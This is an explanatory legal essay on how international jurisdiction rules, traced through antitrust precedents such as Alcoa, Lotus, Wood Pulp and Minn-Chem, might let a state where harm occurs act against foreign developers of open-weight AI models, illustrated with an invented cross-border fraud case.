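# Jurisdiction over Open-Weight AI Models When the Harm Occurs in Another Country

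## Open-weight releases and the three kinds of jurisdiction

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Once a developer publishes such a model, people in any country can use it, and some will use it to harm people in a country where the developer has no office, customers or assets. The authorities there may want to act against the developer or whoever altered the model. The rules of jurisdiction determine whether they may do so, by setting how far one state's legal power reaches over people and events in another. Competition authorities have faced a similar question since the 1940s, when American courts began applying antitrust law to foreign cartels because of their effects in the United States, and most of the useful precedents come from competition cases.

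Below, "home state" means the state where the developer or fine-tuner has its seat and acts, and "affected state" means the state where the harm occurs and whose authorities want to respond.

### How a release works

A model's weights are a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by setting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without further help from the developer. Most releases leave out the training code and training data, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source" models. Someone who has only the weights can run and change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. This limit does little to protect an affected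 state, since the harm comes from running and changing the model.

The weights of *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss family of models, are on Hugging Face, the repository where open models usually appear, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the files, and the download page records their acceptance. This step does not control what happens to the files afterwards, and licence terms are hard to enforce at a distance. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence prohibited it.

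People who download an open-weight model often fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, stress that a fine-tuner can do this without knowing how the original was built, and that the original builder need not know who is fine-tuning it or what for. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models alone had over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China. Hugging Face (2026) reported that independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of all downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Many of them are individuals or small groups who adapt a base model, or compress it to run on cheaper machines, and then upload the result for others.

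The last step is deployment, when somebody runs the original or fine-tuned model, on their own hardware or on rented servers, and puts it to use. Open and closed models differ most at this step. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor how customers use it, limit or cut off their access, update the safeguards and shut the service down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the developer loses all of these controls over each downloaded copy. Developers of open weights also cannot trace a particular misuse back to its source, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote jointly with the safety organisation Concordia AI. A developer may well be unable to tell a regulator who caused the harm. The framework adds that the largest open models need substantial computing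 power and skill to run and fine-tune, so the risk of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

### Why nobody can recall a published copy

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and which was being downloaded over 3 million times a month when the paper was written. OpenAI could not withdraw that model in the same way, because copies people had already downloaded would keep working even if it stopped distributing the files.

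Deleting an open-weight model does not remove the copies other people have made. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a model named WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. After models disappeared from Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, archivists built an index of surviving copies, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A visitor enters a deleted model's name, old address or hash (a string that identifies a file by its exact contents), and the index returns links to copies on Hugging Face.

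Withdrawing a model still helps. Casper and colleagues accept that ending the official supply can make a model much less accessible, and most people will not look for a mirror. But a repository's clean-up tends to be partial. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that the platform had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July it hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, and many of those were still there in November.

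### An invented case

The following example, used throughout, is invented. A lab in State A trains a model with 3×10^25 operations (arithmetic steps, the usual measure of how much computing went into training) and publishes the weights on a repository in State B. Users download them 2 million times, including 40,000 times from State E. A fine-tuner in State C spends 10^21 operations adapting the model. An operator in State D uses the fine-tuned model for fraud that costs victims €50 million worldwide, including €4 million lost by 2,000 people in State E. The lab sells nothing in State E, but State E's regulator wants to act.

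| Role | What the person or firm does | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and publishes the weights | The lab, State A |
| Repository | Stores the files and serves them to downloaders | State B |
| Fine-tuner | Trains the published model further | State C |
| Operator | Runs the fine-tune on its own or rented machines | State D |
| User | Gives the model tasks and takes its output | The operator itself, State D |
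| Victim | Loses money to the fraud | Many countries, including 2,000 people in State E |

Real chains can be shorter, if one firm fills several roles, or much longer. Casper and colleagues observe that open models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across jurisdictions. The EU AI Act's term "provider" does not exactly match any single row.

The fine-tuner used one thirty-thousandth as much computing as the lab. State E accounts for 2% of the downloads and 8% of the losses, and its 2,000 victims lost an average of €2,000 each. State E has two different contacts with the lab's model, the downloads and the fraud, and nothing in the facts connects them. The 40,000 downloads brought the weights into the country, but the fraud came from a fine-tune that an operator was running in State D. Even if the lab had blocked every download from State E, the same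 people could have lost the same €4 million.

### Prescribing, adjudicating, enforcing

The usual English-language reference for the international rules on jurisdiction is the Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, published in 2018 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It is not binding, but courts and governments take it seriously. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) quotes its definitions. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make law applicable to persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its authority to apply law to persons or things, chiefly through courts and administrative tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to use its power "to compel compliance with law". Lawyers distinguish the three kinds because each has different limits.

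Of the three kinds of jurisdiction, enforcement has the strictest limit. *The Customary International Law of Jurisdiction in the Restatement (Fourth)* (Dodge, 2018) explains that, under section 432 of the Restatement, a state may not enforce its law in another state's territory without that state's consent. Suppose State E requires anyone who publishes weights to test them first for usefulness in fraud, and the law covers foreign labs whose models cause losses in State E. Suppose also that international law gives State E jurisdiction to prescribe this rule. Its regulator finds that a lab in State A did no testing and fines it, but the lab ignores the fine. State E's officers cannot enter State A without its consent to empty the lab's bank account or seize its servers, and State A has no general duty to do it for them, so State E collects nothing.

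State E has more freedom to enforce its law within its own borders, and its orders there can concern things in other countries. Dodge, who helped write the Restatement, discusses the American warrant requiring Microsoft to hand over data it stored in Ireland. None of the foreign governments that filed briefs in the case, including Ireland, called this enforcement on foreign soil, because the order was directed at a company inside the United States. The regulator would be in a much stronger position if the lab had a branch or a bank account in State E.

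Of the three kinds of jurisdiction, jurisdiction to adjudicate is the contested one. Dodge, Roberts and Stephan, who wrote the Restatement's jurisdiction chapters, argue in *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018) that apart from immunities, such as those of foreign states, customary international law sets no limit on which defendants a court may hear cases against. French courts take cases because the plaintiff is French, and some American courts take them because someone served papers on the defendant during a brief visit. Other states do not protest that this is unlawful, but only decline to enforce the judgments. Ryngaert thinks this argument goes too far, since a court that hears a dispute with no real link to its country can intrude on another state's affairs as much as a legislature can. On either view, if State E's regulator wins a judgment based on a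 thin link to the lab, it will probably be worth little in State A.

A court can also try a case under another state's law. In litigation over oil spills in Nigeria, a Dutch appeal court took jurisdiction over Shell and its Nigerian subsidiary, and later judged liability under Nigerian law. Victims in State E might likewise sue the lab in its home courts in State A, which might decide the claim under State E's law, depending on their rules for choosing the governing law.

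### On what grounds a state may prescribe

The Restatement's general test, in section 407, is that a state may regulate something if there is a "genuine connection" between the two. Six kinds of connection usually qualify. Criddle (2024), in *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, collects the wording for each, and Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* supplies most of the examples:

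- Territory: people, property and conduct inside the state.
- Effects: conduct abroad that has a substantial effect inside the state, such as a foreign price-fixing agreement.
- Nationality: what the state's own nationals do abroad, such as bribing foreign officials.
- Nationality of the victim: conduct abroad that harms the state's nationals, a ground that states widely accept for terrorist offences and less clearly for others.
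- Protection of the state: foreigners' conduct abroad against its security or a few other basic interests, as in espionage or counterfeiting.
- Universal: a short list of offences, among them piracy, genocide and torture, that any state may punish without a specific link.

State E can rule out most of these grounds for jurisdiction over the lab. The lab is foreign and acted abroad. Fraud against private people does not threaten State E's security and is not among the crimes subject to universal jurisdiction. The victims' nationality might support jurisdiction, but that ground is weakly established for ordinary economic crime. State E has territorial jurisdiction over anyone who downloaded the weights there, but they are not accused of anything. The remaining ground is effects, which raises the questions of whether €4 million is substantial and whether the loss is an effect of the lab's publication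 or only of what the operator did.

The phrase "genuine connection" does not settle such questions. Ryngaert regrets that the drafters left it undefined and asks whether a payment between foreigners has a genuine connection with the United States just because it clears in dollars through an American bank. There is similar doubt about a file that passes from a server in State B to a laptop in State E.

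A valid claim by State E does not displace the claims of other states. State A can regulate the lab, State B the repository, State C the fine-tuner and State D the operator, each on the basis of territory. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, customary international law has no rule for ranking overlapping claims. All five states can therefore legislate for parts of the same chain of events, and their laws may conflict.

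Criddle raises a deeper objection. He argues that a people's right to self-determination narrows all these grounds, so a state wrongs another people when it subjects them, on their own territory, to rules they never accepted. He excepts norms that the other people has embraced, for instance by treaty. Most international lawyers do not draw the limits so tightly, but his argument applies differently to State E's possible targets. If State E prosecutes the operator for fraud, it applies a prohibition that State D very probably has as well. If it fines the lab for publishing untested weights, it may be imposing a duty that State A considered and rejected. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no consensus on what risk management open weights require.

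## Why competition law came to reach conduct abroad

Competition law forbids firms to fix prices, divide up markets or abuse a monopoly. The main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, applies to "every contract" in restraint of trade, and those words do not limit it to contracts made in the United States. American judges first read a territorial limit into the Act and then, between 1909 and 1945, abandoned most of it. Europe and Asia later reached similar results in other ways.

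### The strict territorial rule

In 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court decided American Banana v. United Fruit, a dispute between two American companies over a plantation in Central America. A planter named McConnell had started growing bananas in Panama in 1903 and was building a railway to carry the fruit out. United Fruit, which dominated the trade, told him to combine with it or stop. American Banana bought him out in 1904. A month later Costa Rican soldiers, allegedly at United Fruit's instigation, seized part of the plantation and stopped work on the railway. A Costa Rican court then awarded the land to a third man, who sold it to United Fruit's agents. American Banana sued in the United States for three times its losses, as the Sherman Act allows private plaintiffs to do.

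Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, rejected the claim without a trial. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*, he was startled by the idea that American law might govern the alleged acts, not by the allegations themselves. The "general and almost universal rule", he wrote, was that the law of the country where someone acts decides whether the act is lawful. Another country that caught that person and applied its own standards would treat him unjustly and interfere with a fellow sovereign. Holmes concluded that, in case of doubt, a statute applies only within the legislature's territory, and that "every person" means every person subject to its laws, "not all that the legislator subsequently may be able to catch". It made no difference that both companies were American. He allowed exceptions, including piracy and acts abroad that immediately affect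 national interests.

Under this rule, if State A permits the lab to publish its weights, State E has no claim against the lab at all.

The rule weakened long before 1945. *Regulating Competition Abroad*, a paper on the history of American antitrust, attributes this to inconsistent policies in Congress and to a series of cases that judges distinguished from *American Banana*. In several of those cases, foreign participants had sent agents into the United States to carry out part of the plan, so the courts could point to some conduct on American soil.

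### What the Lotus judgment allowed

International law was also changing. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus struck a Turkish collier, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities prosecuted the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France and Turkey took their dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that permitted the prosecution. Turkey replied that it was free to prosecute unless some rule forbade it.

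In 1927 the Court decided for Turkey, on its president's casting vote. It held that a state may, on its own territory, legislate about events abroad and try people for them as it thinks best, unless a specific rule prohibits this. It found no such rule for collisions at sea. The Court also relied on the narrower ground that the deaths took place on a Turkish ship, which it treated like Turkish territory, and that courts in many countries already regarded an offence as committed wherever its effects occurred. Judge Loder dissented, defending the territorial view that a state's criminal law cannot extend to what a foreigner does on foreign soil without infringing the other state's sovereign rights.

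Lawyers still cite Lotus, with reservations. Ryngaert, van der Wilt and Santos Vara (2018), in *Jurisdiction*, call it authoritative "despite its obvious flaws" but find that domestic courts have mostly declined to follow its presumption of freedom and instead ask the state to name a recognised ground, such as territory or nationality. Treaties of 1952, 1958 and 1982 reversed the result for collisions, as Serdy (2026) recounts in a defence of the judgment for its centenary. Csernus, in *Might contain traces of Lotus*, shows that two recent international decisions still rely heavily on its reasoning. In one of them, the Enrica Lexie award of 2020, the arbitrators held that India and Italy both had jurisdiction over Italian servicemen on an Italian merchant ship who had shot two Indian fishermen they mistook for pirates.

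A regulator that argues only that nothing forbids its action will therefore persuade few courts today. The narrower ground is safer. Serdy says it requires at least one element that the prosecutor must prove to occur on the prosecuting state's ship or, by extension, its territory. A victim's loss in State E is an element of the operator's fraud but not of publishing weights, so Lotus helps State E much more against the operator than against the lab.

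### Alcoa, step by step

American courts abandoned the territorial rule for foreign cartels in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), known as *Alcoa*. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, made the final decision because too few Supreme Court justices were free to hear the case. Most of Judge Learned Hand's opinion concerns Alcoa's monopoly in the United States, but the part on foreign conduct concerns Aluminium Limited, a Canadian company that had taken over Alcoa's foreign properties in 1928 and had largely the same shareholders.

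In July 1931 Aluminium Limited and five producers from France, Germany, Switzerland and Britain agreed to set up a Swiss company, the Alliance. Each producer held shares, and the Alliance set how much aluminium a member could make per share. Every year it also set a price at which it would buy any unsold part of a member's quota, so members had little reason to sell for less. They soon decided that shipments to the United States would not count towards the quotas. From 1936 a member could exceed its allowance but paid a royalty that rose with the excess, and the Alliance divided the money among the members. The members agreed to count shipments to the United States under this new system, which they followed until March 1938.

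Hand accepted that Alcoa had not joined the agreement. That left a Canadian company, which had made the agreement abroad with other foreign companies. Courts had already applied the Sherman Act to American firms' conduct abroad (Raymond, 1967, *A New Look at the Jurisdiction in ALCOA*). In this case, no American firm took part and nobody had acted in the United States, so the effect on American trade was the only basis for jurisdiction.

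Hand reasoned that an American court had to ask only whether Congress meant to impose liability and whether the Constitution allowed it. But he read the Act's general words in light of the limits that nations customarily observe, and concluded that Congress had not meant to punish conduct with no consequences in the United States.

Hand then considered two kinds of foreign agreement. Some affect American imports unintentionally. Almost any cut in supply in Europe or South America could do so, and condemning all such agreements would cause so much international trouble that he inferred Congress did not mean the Act to cover them. Others are intended to affect American imports but have no effect on them. He assumed, without deciding, that the Act does not cover these either. Liability therefore required both an intention to affect imports and an actual effect on them.

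The government proved intent easily, since the members had changed their rules in 1936 expressly to bring American imports under the quotas. The effect was harder to prove. The trial judge had found none, because imports rose under the new agreement, from an average of about 15 million pounds in 1932–35 to about 33 million from 1936 to early 1938. Hand answered that American production had risen faster, from about 96 million pounds to 262 million, so that imports had fallen from 15.6% of domestic output to 12.6%. He concluded that the rise in imports did not rule out an effect, but that the evidence did not settle whether the quotas had reduced imports.

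The outcome then depended on the burden of proof, which Hand held passed to Aluminium Limited once the government had proved intent. He reasoned that a general restraint on production will normally reduce supply to every market, and that producers who deliberately apply it to one market presumably expect it to work there. They also know the facts of their own trade better than the government does, and Aluminium Limited had itself insisted on counting American imports. The company had not shown that the royalties made no difference, so the court held the 1936 agreement unlawful. The government did not also have to show that American prices had risen.

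Hand presumed an effect from the members' intention, so the most famous effects case contains no proof of one. State E's regulator could not rely on that presumption against the lab, because the lab published its model to the world at large and had no plan concerning State E. Raymond would not treat the lack of intention as a bar to jurisdiction. In his view, intent can be an element of an offence, but a state's power over a foreigner cannot depend on the foreigner's intent.

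### "Settled law" and the governments that disagreed

Hand wrote, and Aluminium Limited had conceded, that it was "settled law" that a state may penalise foreigners for conduct abroad if it condemns the consequences on its territory. He cited criminal cases in support. In Strassheim v. Daily (1911), two years after American Banana, Holmes himself had held that Michigan could try a man for defrauding it from Illinois. In Ford v. United States (1927), the defendants had stayed on a British ship off California while conspiring to smuggle liquor ashore.

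Those precedents were sound, but they did not quite cover a cartel. In the fraud case, the harm inside the territory was the immediate result of the crime. Raymond quotes the British scholar F. A. Mann, who called the effect in Alcoa only an "indirect and remote repercussion" of a restraint that the firms had completed abroad. Raymond contrasts it with poisonous fumes drifting over a border, which the receiving state may plainly forbid. Hand had extended a rule about direct harm to harm that passes through a market. The politics of the time helped. *Regulating Competition Abroad* argues that the known links between cartels and European fascism pushed American policy towards acting against cartels overseas.

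Other governments objected that the United States was regulating business between foreigners on foreign soil. In 1960 an American grand jury investigated the shipping industry, including foreign lines that ran between Mexico and Japan, and ten governments protested. In 1962 a New York court applied Alcoa's reasoning to agreements between Swiss watchmakers and other foreign firms. Switzerland protested, and in 1965 the US Justice Department agreed to a milder order, which did not change the effects doctrine. Criddle describes fierce opposition from Canada, Europe and Latin America, and some countries passed blocking statutes, which forbid firms to comply with foreign orders.

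The United States had once objected to this kind of jurisdiction. In 1886 Mexico arrested an American named Cutting over an article he had published in Texas about a Mexican citizen. The American government protested that Mexican courts could not try him for an offence committed and completed in his own country. Raymond recalls the episode to show how much American practice had changed. A lab that publishes weights in State A and faces proceedings in State E could object on much the same grounds.

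### The European routes

The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, also wanted to stop foreign cartels, and its Court of Justice found ways to do so without adopting the American theory. In 1969 the European Commission fined ten dye manufacturers for coordinating price increases. One was ICI, from Britain, which had not yet joined the Community. The Commission claimed jurisdiction because the increases affected the common market, and the British government protested.

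In its 1972 Dyestuffs judgment, the Court upheld the fine without ruling on the effects theory. ICI had told its subsidiaries inside the Community what prices to charge. A subsidiary that merely carries out its parent's instructions does not act independently on the market, so the Court attributed the subsidiaries' conduct to ICI and treated ICI as having itself acted inside the Community.

This reasoning works only against a firm that has a subsidiary in the territory. Many of the Community's suppliers of wood pulp, the raw material of paper, had none and sold to European buyers from Canada, the United States, Sweden and Finland. The Commission found in 1984 that they had coordinated prices. The Court ruled on the producers' challenge in *A Ahlstrom Osakeyhtio And Others v Commission Of The European Communities* (1988), known to lawyers as Wood Pulp, and established a second basis for jurisdiction.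 It distinguished making a cartel agreement from implementing it, and held that jurisdiction depends on where the agreement is implemented, because firms could otherwise escape the rules by signing elsewhere. The producers had implemented their agreement in the Community by selling there at the coordinated prices, whether through subsidiaries, agents or branches. The Court called this ordinary territorial jurisdiction.

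Implementation and effects usually occur together, but not always. If foreign producers agreed to stop supplying Europe, buyers there would suffer, but it is doubtful that the producers would have implemented their agreement in Europe. The Court also annulled the Commission's decision against KEA, an American export association that had recommended prices to its members, because KEA had played no separate part in implementing those prices in the Community. A lab that publishes weights and sells nothing in State E is more like KEA than like the pulp producers, though State E could argue that the 40,000 downloads amount to supply. The Court did not expressly accept an effects test until its Intel judgment of 2017.

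Other legislatures wrote effects into their statutes:

- Germany's competition act has since 1958 covered restraints that take effect in Germany even if firms cause them abroad.
- South Korea added a clause in 2004 on foreign conduct that affects its market. Its authority had already fined foreign makers of graphite electrodes two years earlier.
- China's law, in force since 2008, covers monopolistic conduct abroad that eliminates or restricts competition on the Chinese market.
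- India's act lets the competition authority inquire into agreements made abroad that harm competition in India.

By Criddle's count, more than 130 countries now have competition laws, and many of them cover foreign firms. He attributes part of the spread to pressure from the United States, the European Commission and international lenders. Governments that had protested against the effects doctrine now use it, which makes it hard for them to call it unlawful in principle. But weaker states rarely enforce their laws against firms abroad. If State E is small, its regulator may have an effects clause that it has never used against a foreign company.

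### What justifies the reach, and who has no vote

Defenders of the effects doctrine usually start with the risk of evasion, as the Court did in Wood Pulp. If a cartel were subject only to the law of the place where it met, its members would meet in a country that tolerated cartels. Metzger, an American law professor cited by Raymond, warned that private firms would then have "a free field" to restrain trade.

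Another defence of applying competition law abroad is that buyers who pay a cartel's prices do not vote in the country where the cartel operates, so its legislature has little reason to consider their losses. Timberg, another lawyer whom Raymond cites, answered the charge of overreach by arguing that if American courts left foreign cartels alone, private firms abroad would in effect be exercising jurisdiction over Americans.

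The home state may even profit. Suppose a cartel overcharges its customers by €100 million and collects €95 million of that from buyers abroad. The other €5 million only moves between residents, so the country is about €95 million richer for leaving the cartel alone. Legislatures have acted on this reasoning. The American Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918, for example, exempts export associations from the Sherman Act as long as they do not restrain trade at home, and KEA operated under it.

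Only some of these arguments apply to open weights. State E's 2,000 victims have no more say in State A than a cartel's foreign customers would. Developers could also move to states that have no rules on releases, so the worry about evasion applies too. The argument from profit does not apply, because the €4 million went to an operator in State D and State A gains nothing from it. State A may favour open releases because they help its own research and industry, but they also benefit users in State E, whereas an overcharge benefits nobody outside the cartel.

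The argument from representation also counts against the affected state. The lab's staff and State A's citizens cannot vote in State E, yet State E's rule would decide what they may publish. Criddle discusses Austen Parrish's argument that laws people have not chosen and cannot change threaten democracy. Criddle thinks such laws do not violate anyone's individual rights, because human rights treaties promise citizens a vote only in their own state. He therefore bases the objection on the rights of peoples. He thinks it is especially serious when the United States or the EU applies its competition rules to countries with centrally planned economies, whose people have not embraced open markets.

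Serdy takes a milder view of jurisdiction over conduct abroad, arguing that overlapping claims are unavoidable when land is divided into states. For Serdy, the practical task is to stop a state with a weak link to the events from displacing one with a stronger link.

However authority is allocated, some of those affected have no vote. The victims in State E have none if State A alone decides, and the lab has none if State E decides. The problem is smaller where both states forbid the same conduct, as States D and E very probably do with fraud. States agree on parts of competition law but still differ over mergers, the bundling of products and compulsory patent licences.

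### Why the doctrine suited cartels

A price-fixing cartel can collect an overcharge in a country only by supplying buyers there, so its sales connect it to that country and its invoices show roughly how large the effect is. Firms that sell in a country also tend to have customers there who owe them money, and often a bank account or subsidiary, all of which a court can reach. State E has no invoices or similar records to link downloads of the lab's model to the fraud.

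Cartels also tend to be small. Six producers signed the Alliance agreement, and the Commission fined ten firms in Dyestuffs. A price agreement holds only if the producers of most of the supply join, but each added member makes it harder to police, so cartels work best in industries with a few large producers who know one another. An investigator who finds the agreement can usually identify the defendants from it. The people who handled the lab's model made no agreement with one another, and anyone who downloads the file can start another chain.

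Finally, most states now agree that secret price-fixing is wrong. In the 1930s, European governments often tolerated cartels and sometimes organised them, which is one reason American cases caused so much anger after the war. As other countries adopted similar prohibitions, a foreign fine for price-fixing caused less offence, because the firm's own authorities might have imposed one themselves. States have not reached similar agreement on mandatory tests before an open-weight release, so if State E fined the lab for skipping them, it would be enforcing a rule that other governments had not yet accepted, as the United States was in 1945.

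## How courts and legislatures limited that reach

After Alcoa, American judges agreed that the Sherman Act could apply to a foreign cartel, but they described the effect it needed to have in the United States differently. Congress responded with the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 ("the 1982 Act"). It wanted to give every court the same test and to leave American exporters free to make deals that harmed no one in the United States. The EU's courts later settled on a similarly worded test. Meanwhile, the U.S. Supreme Court has made it hard to regulate conduct abroad under federal statutes that contain no effects test.

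### The 1982 Act, clause by clause

The Act, whose text is in the U.S. Code's *Conduct involving trade or commerce with foreign nations* (2024), generally excludes conduct involving foreign trade or commerce from the Sherman Act, then brings some of it back in. If American exporters agree to overcharge buyers in Brazil and nobody in the United States is harmed, the buyers cannot sue under the Sherman Act.

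Lawyers often call the exclusion's parenthesis, "other than import trade or import commerce", the import exception. Judge Wood (2012), in *Minn-Chem, Incorporated, et al v. Agrium Incorporated, et al*, a decision of the federal appeals court in Chicago, thought the name misleading. Imports never leave the Sherman Act, so someone who buys directly from a foreign cartel does not need an exception to bring them back under it. That buyer must still show that the cartel intended and produced a substantial effect in the United States, as Alcoa required and the Supreme Court confirmed in 1993. Wood treated imports differently because she thought foreign firms that want to earn money in American markets should expect to comply with American law.

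Other conduct in foreign trade comes back under the Sherman Act only if it meets two conditions. First, it must have a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on commerce inside the United States, on American imports, or on the trade of an American exporter. If the effect is on an exporter's trade, the exporter can claim only for injury to export business in the United States. Second, the effect must be one that "gives rise to" a claim under the Sherman Act. Wood pointed out that the second condition protects many foreign firms, because joint selling is often lawful, in which case no claim arises, however large the effect.

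Courts used to treat these conditions as limits on their own power to hear a case. Wood's court abandoned that view in 2012 and made them part of what the plaintiff has to prove. The change matters most at the start of a lawsuit, when a judge who doubts the court's power may weigh evidence, but a judge testing the claim must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The same conditions apply when the government sues.

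### What makes an effect "direct"

Judges found the word "direct" the hardest part of the test. In 1983 LSL Biotechnologies, an American seed company, and Hazera, an Israeli one, agreed to develop a tomato that could ripen on the vine in Mexico and still be fresh when it reached shops in the northern United States in winter. They divided the world into sales territories, and LSL received North America. They bred a gene that slows ripening into tomato seed, and LSL patented the tomatoes and seeds that contained it. The partners later fell out, and after mediation in Israel they added a clause that barred Hazera from selling long-life tomato seed in North America once their contract ended. The contract ended in 1996.

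The U.S. Department of Justice sued in 2000, alleging that the defendants together held more than 70% of the market for fresh-market tomato seed and that Hazera would probably have become a significant competitor without the clause. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of the case by two votes to one in *United States v. LSL Biotechnologies* (opinion attached to the department's *United States of America's Petition for Panel Rehearing*). The majority held that an effect is direct if it follows as an "immediate consequence" of what the defendant did, a definition it took from a Supreme Court decision on when people may sue foreign governments.

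Hazera did not yet have a suitable seed that avoided LSL's patent, so any benefit to American shoppers depended on "uncertain intervening developments". The majority also saw no evidence that LSL would charge Mexican growers more. It accepted that shutting out a foreign competitor could have a direct effect if the competitor already had the product, or if its absence was already leading other firms to spend less on research.

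In asking for a rehearing, the department argued that directness is about causation and that the majority had confused it with speed and certainty. A bullet fired from farther away hits its target just as directly, although it takes longer to arrive and is more likely to miss. The department also warned that the ruling would protect firms that suppress a competitor before it has anything to sell.

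The Seventh Circuit, where Wood was a judge, adopted the department's reading in *Minn-Chem*, a case about potash, a mineral used in fertiliser. According to the buyers' complaint, seven companies that produced about 71% of the world's potash cut output together, and the price rose by at least 600% between 2003 and 2008. The United States imported 5.3 million of the 6.2 million tons it used in 2008. The producers first negotiated prices in Brazil, India and China, then used those prices as benchmarks for American customers. In May 2004 they raised the price for some foreign customers by $20 a ton, and the American price soon rose by the same amount.

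Most of the American purchases were plainly import trade. The harder question concerned Canpotex, a joint sales company that three of the producers used outside Canada and the United States. Canpotex sold nothing to American buyers, but it had allegedly helped force a higher price on China, and that price then served as a benchmark for other sellers' exports to the United States.

Wood held that a direct effect needs only "a reasonably proximate causal nexus", much as accident law holds people responsible for harm that is not too remote from what they did. The decision on foreign governments concerned a statute that says only "direct", and the Supreme Court had refused to read "substantial" or "foreseeable" into it. The 1982 Act contains all three words. Requiring effects to be immediate as well would leave the test with little use, since the most immediate effects come from imports, which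 the Act does not exclude anyway. On that reading the complaint described a direct effect, so the case could continue. One producer, Mosaic, asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling but then settled, according to *Minn-Chem, Inc. v. Agrium Inc*, a page by its lawyers.

Two years later the Second Circuit's *Lotes Co., Ltd. v. Hon Hai Precision Industry Co.* (2014) followed Minn-Chem. Lotes, a Taiwanese firm, made USB connectors in China. Its competitors in the Foxconn group had promised to license the patents for a new USB standard without charge. Lotes alleged that, to take over the market, the competitors broke this promise and sued its Chinese subsidiaries for infringement. It claimed this would raise the price of connectors, and therefore the price Americans paid for computers containing them.

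The trial judge had applied the Ninth Circuit's definition and found this chain too long. The appeal judges thought that definition was only about distance in space and time, even though harm often passes through many layers of a supply chain. They preferred the usual causation questions, such as whether the harm was a natural or probable consequence of the conduct and whether some other cause intervened. They noted that the dictionary the Ninth Circuit had quoted also defines "direct" as having a close causal relationship.

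| Case | How the conduct would affect Americans | If "direct" means an immediate consequence | If "direct" means reasonably proximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LSL* (2004) | Hazera stays out of North America, so a better winter tomato may never appear | Not direct, the court held | Direct, according to the government and the dissenting judge |
| *Minn-Chem* (2012) | Cartel raises prices in China, and sellers copy them in the United States | Doubtful for Canpotex | Direct, the court held, if the allegations were true |
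| *Lotes* (2014) | Patent suits in China make connectors dearer, then computers | Not direct, the trial judge held | The appeal court left this open |

The choice of definition probably mattered most to Canpotex. The LSL majority thought Hazera's lack of a seed would defeat the claim under any definition. Lotes lost because of the last clause of the Act, even though the appeal court had adopted the more generous definition. The two definitions give different results when harm passes through another market, or when it depends on someone else's later decision that is predictable but has not yet happened. The fraud in State E depended on two such decisions, one by the fine-tuner and one by the operator.

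American courts remain divided, so a plaintiff with a choice of courts has a reason to sue in New York or Chicago. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Guidelines for International Enforcement and Cooperation* (2017) use the proximate reading, as JD Supra's *DOJ and FTC Release Updated Antitrust Guidelines for International Enforcement and Cooperation* reports. The guidelines also read import trade broadly, so a defendant need not itself import anything. McIntyre's *The FTAIA's "Domestic Effects" Exception* defends the Ninth Circuit's reading.

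### Empagran and harm suffered elsewhere

In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche Ltd. v. Empagran S.A.* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether buyers harmed by a global cartel in other countries can sue in the United States if the cartel also harmed Americans. Makers and distributors of vitamins had allegedly fixed prices around the world. Some of the buyers who sued were foreign companies that had bought their vitamins entirely outside American commerce, and the trial judge dismissed their claims.

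The appeals court in Washington reinstated the foreign buyers' claims by two votes to one. *Roche v. Empagran* (2004), a law review note, explains that the majority assumed the higher prices abroad were independent of the higher prices in the United States, but held that this did not matter because the Act was meant to deter price-fixing. On this view, the effect in the United States only had to give someone a claim, and it had given one to the American buyers.

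The U.S. Department of Justice sided with the cartel's members in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners*, telling the Supreme Court that the ruling would make international cartels harder to uncover and break up. Much of that work depends on cartel members who confess in return for leniency, and they would have less reason to confess if buyers from every country could then sue them in America for triple damages.

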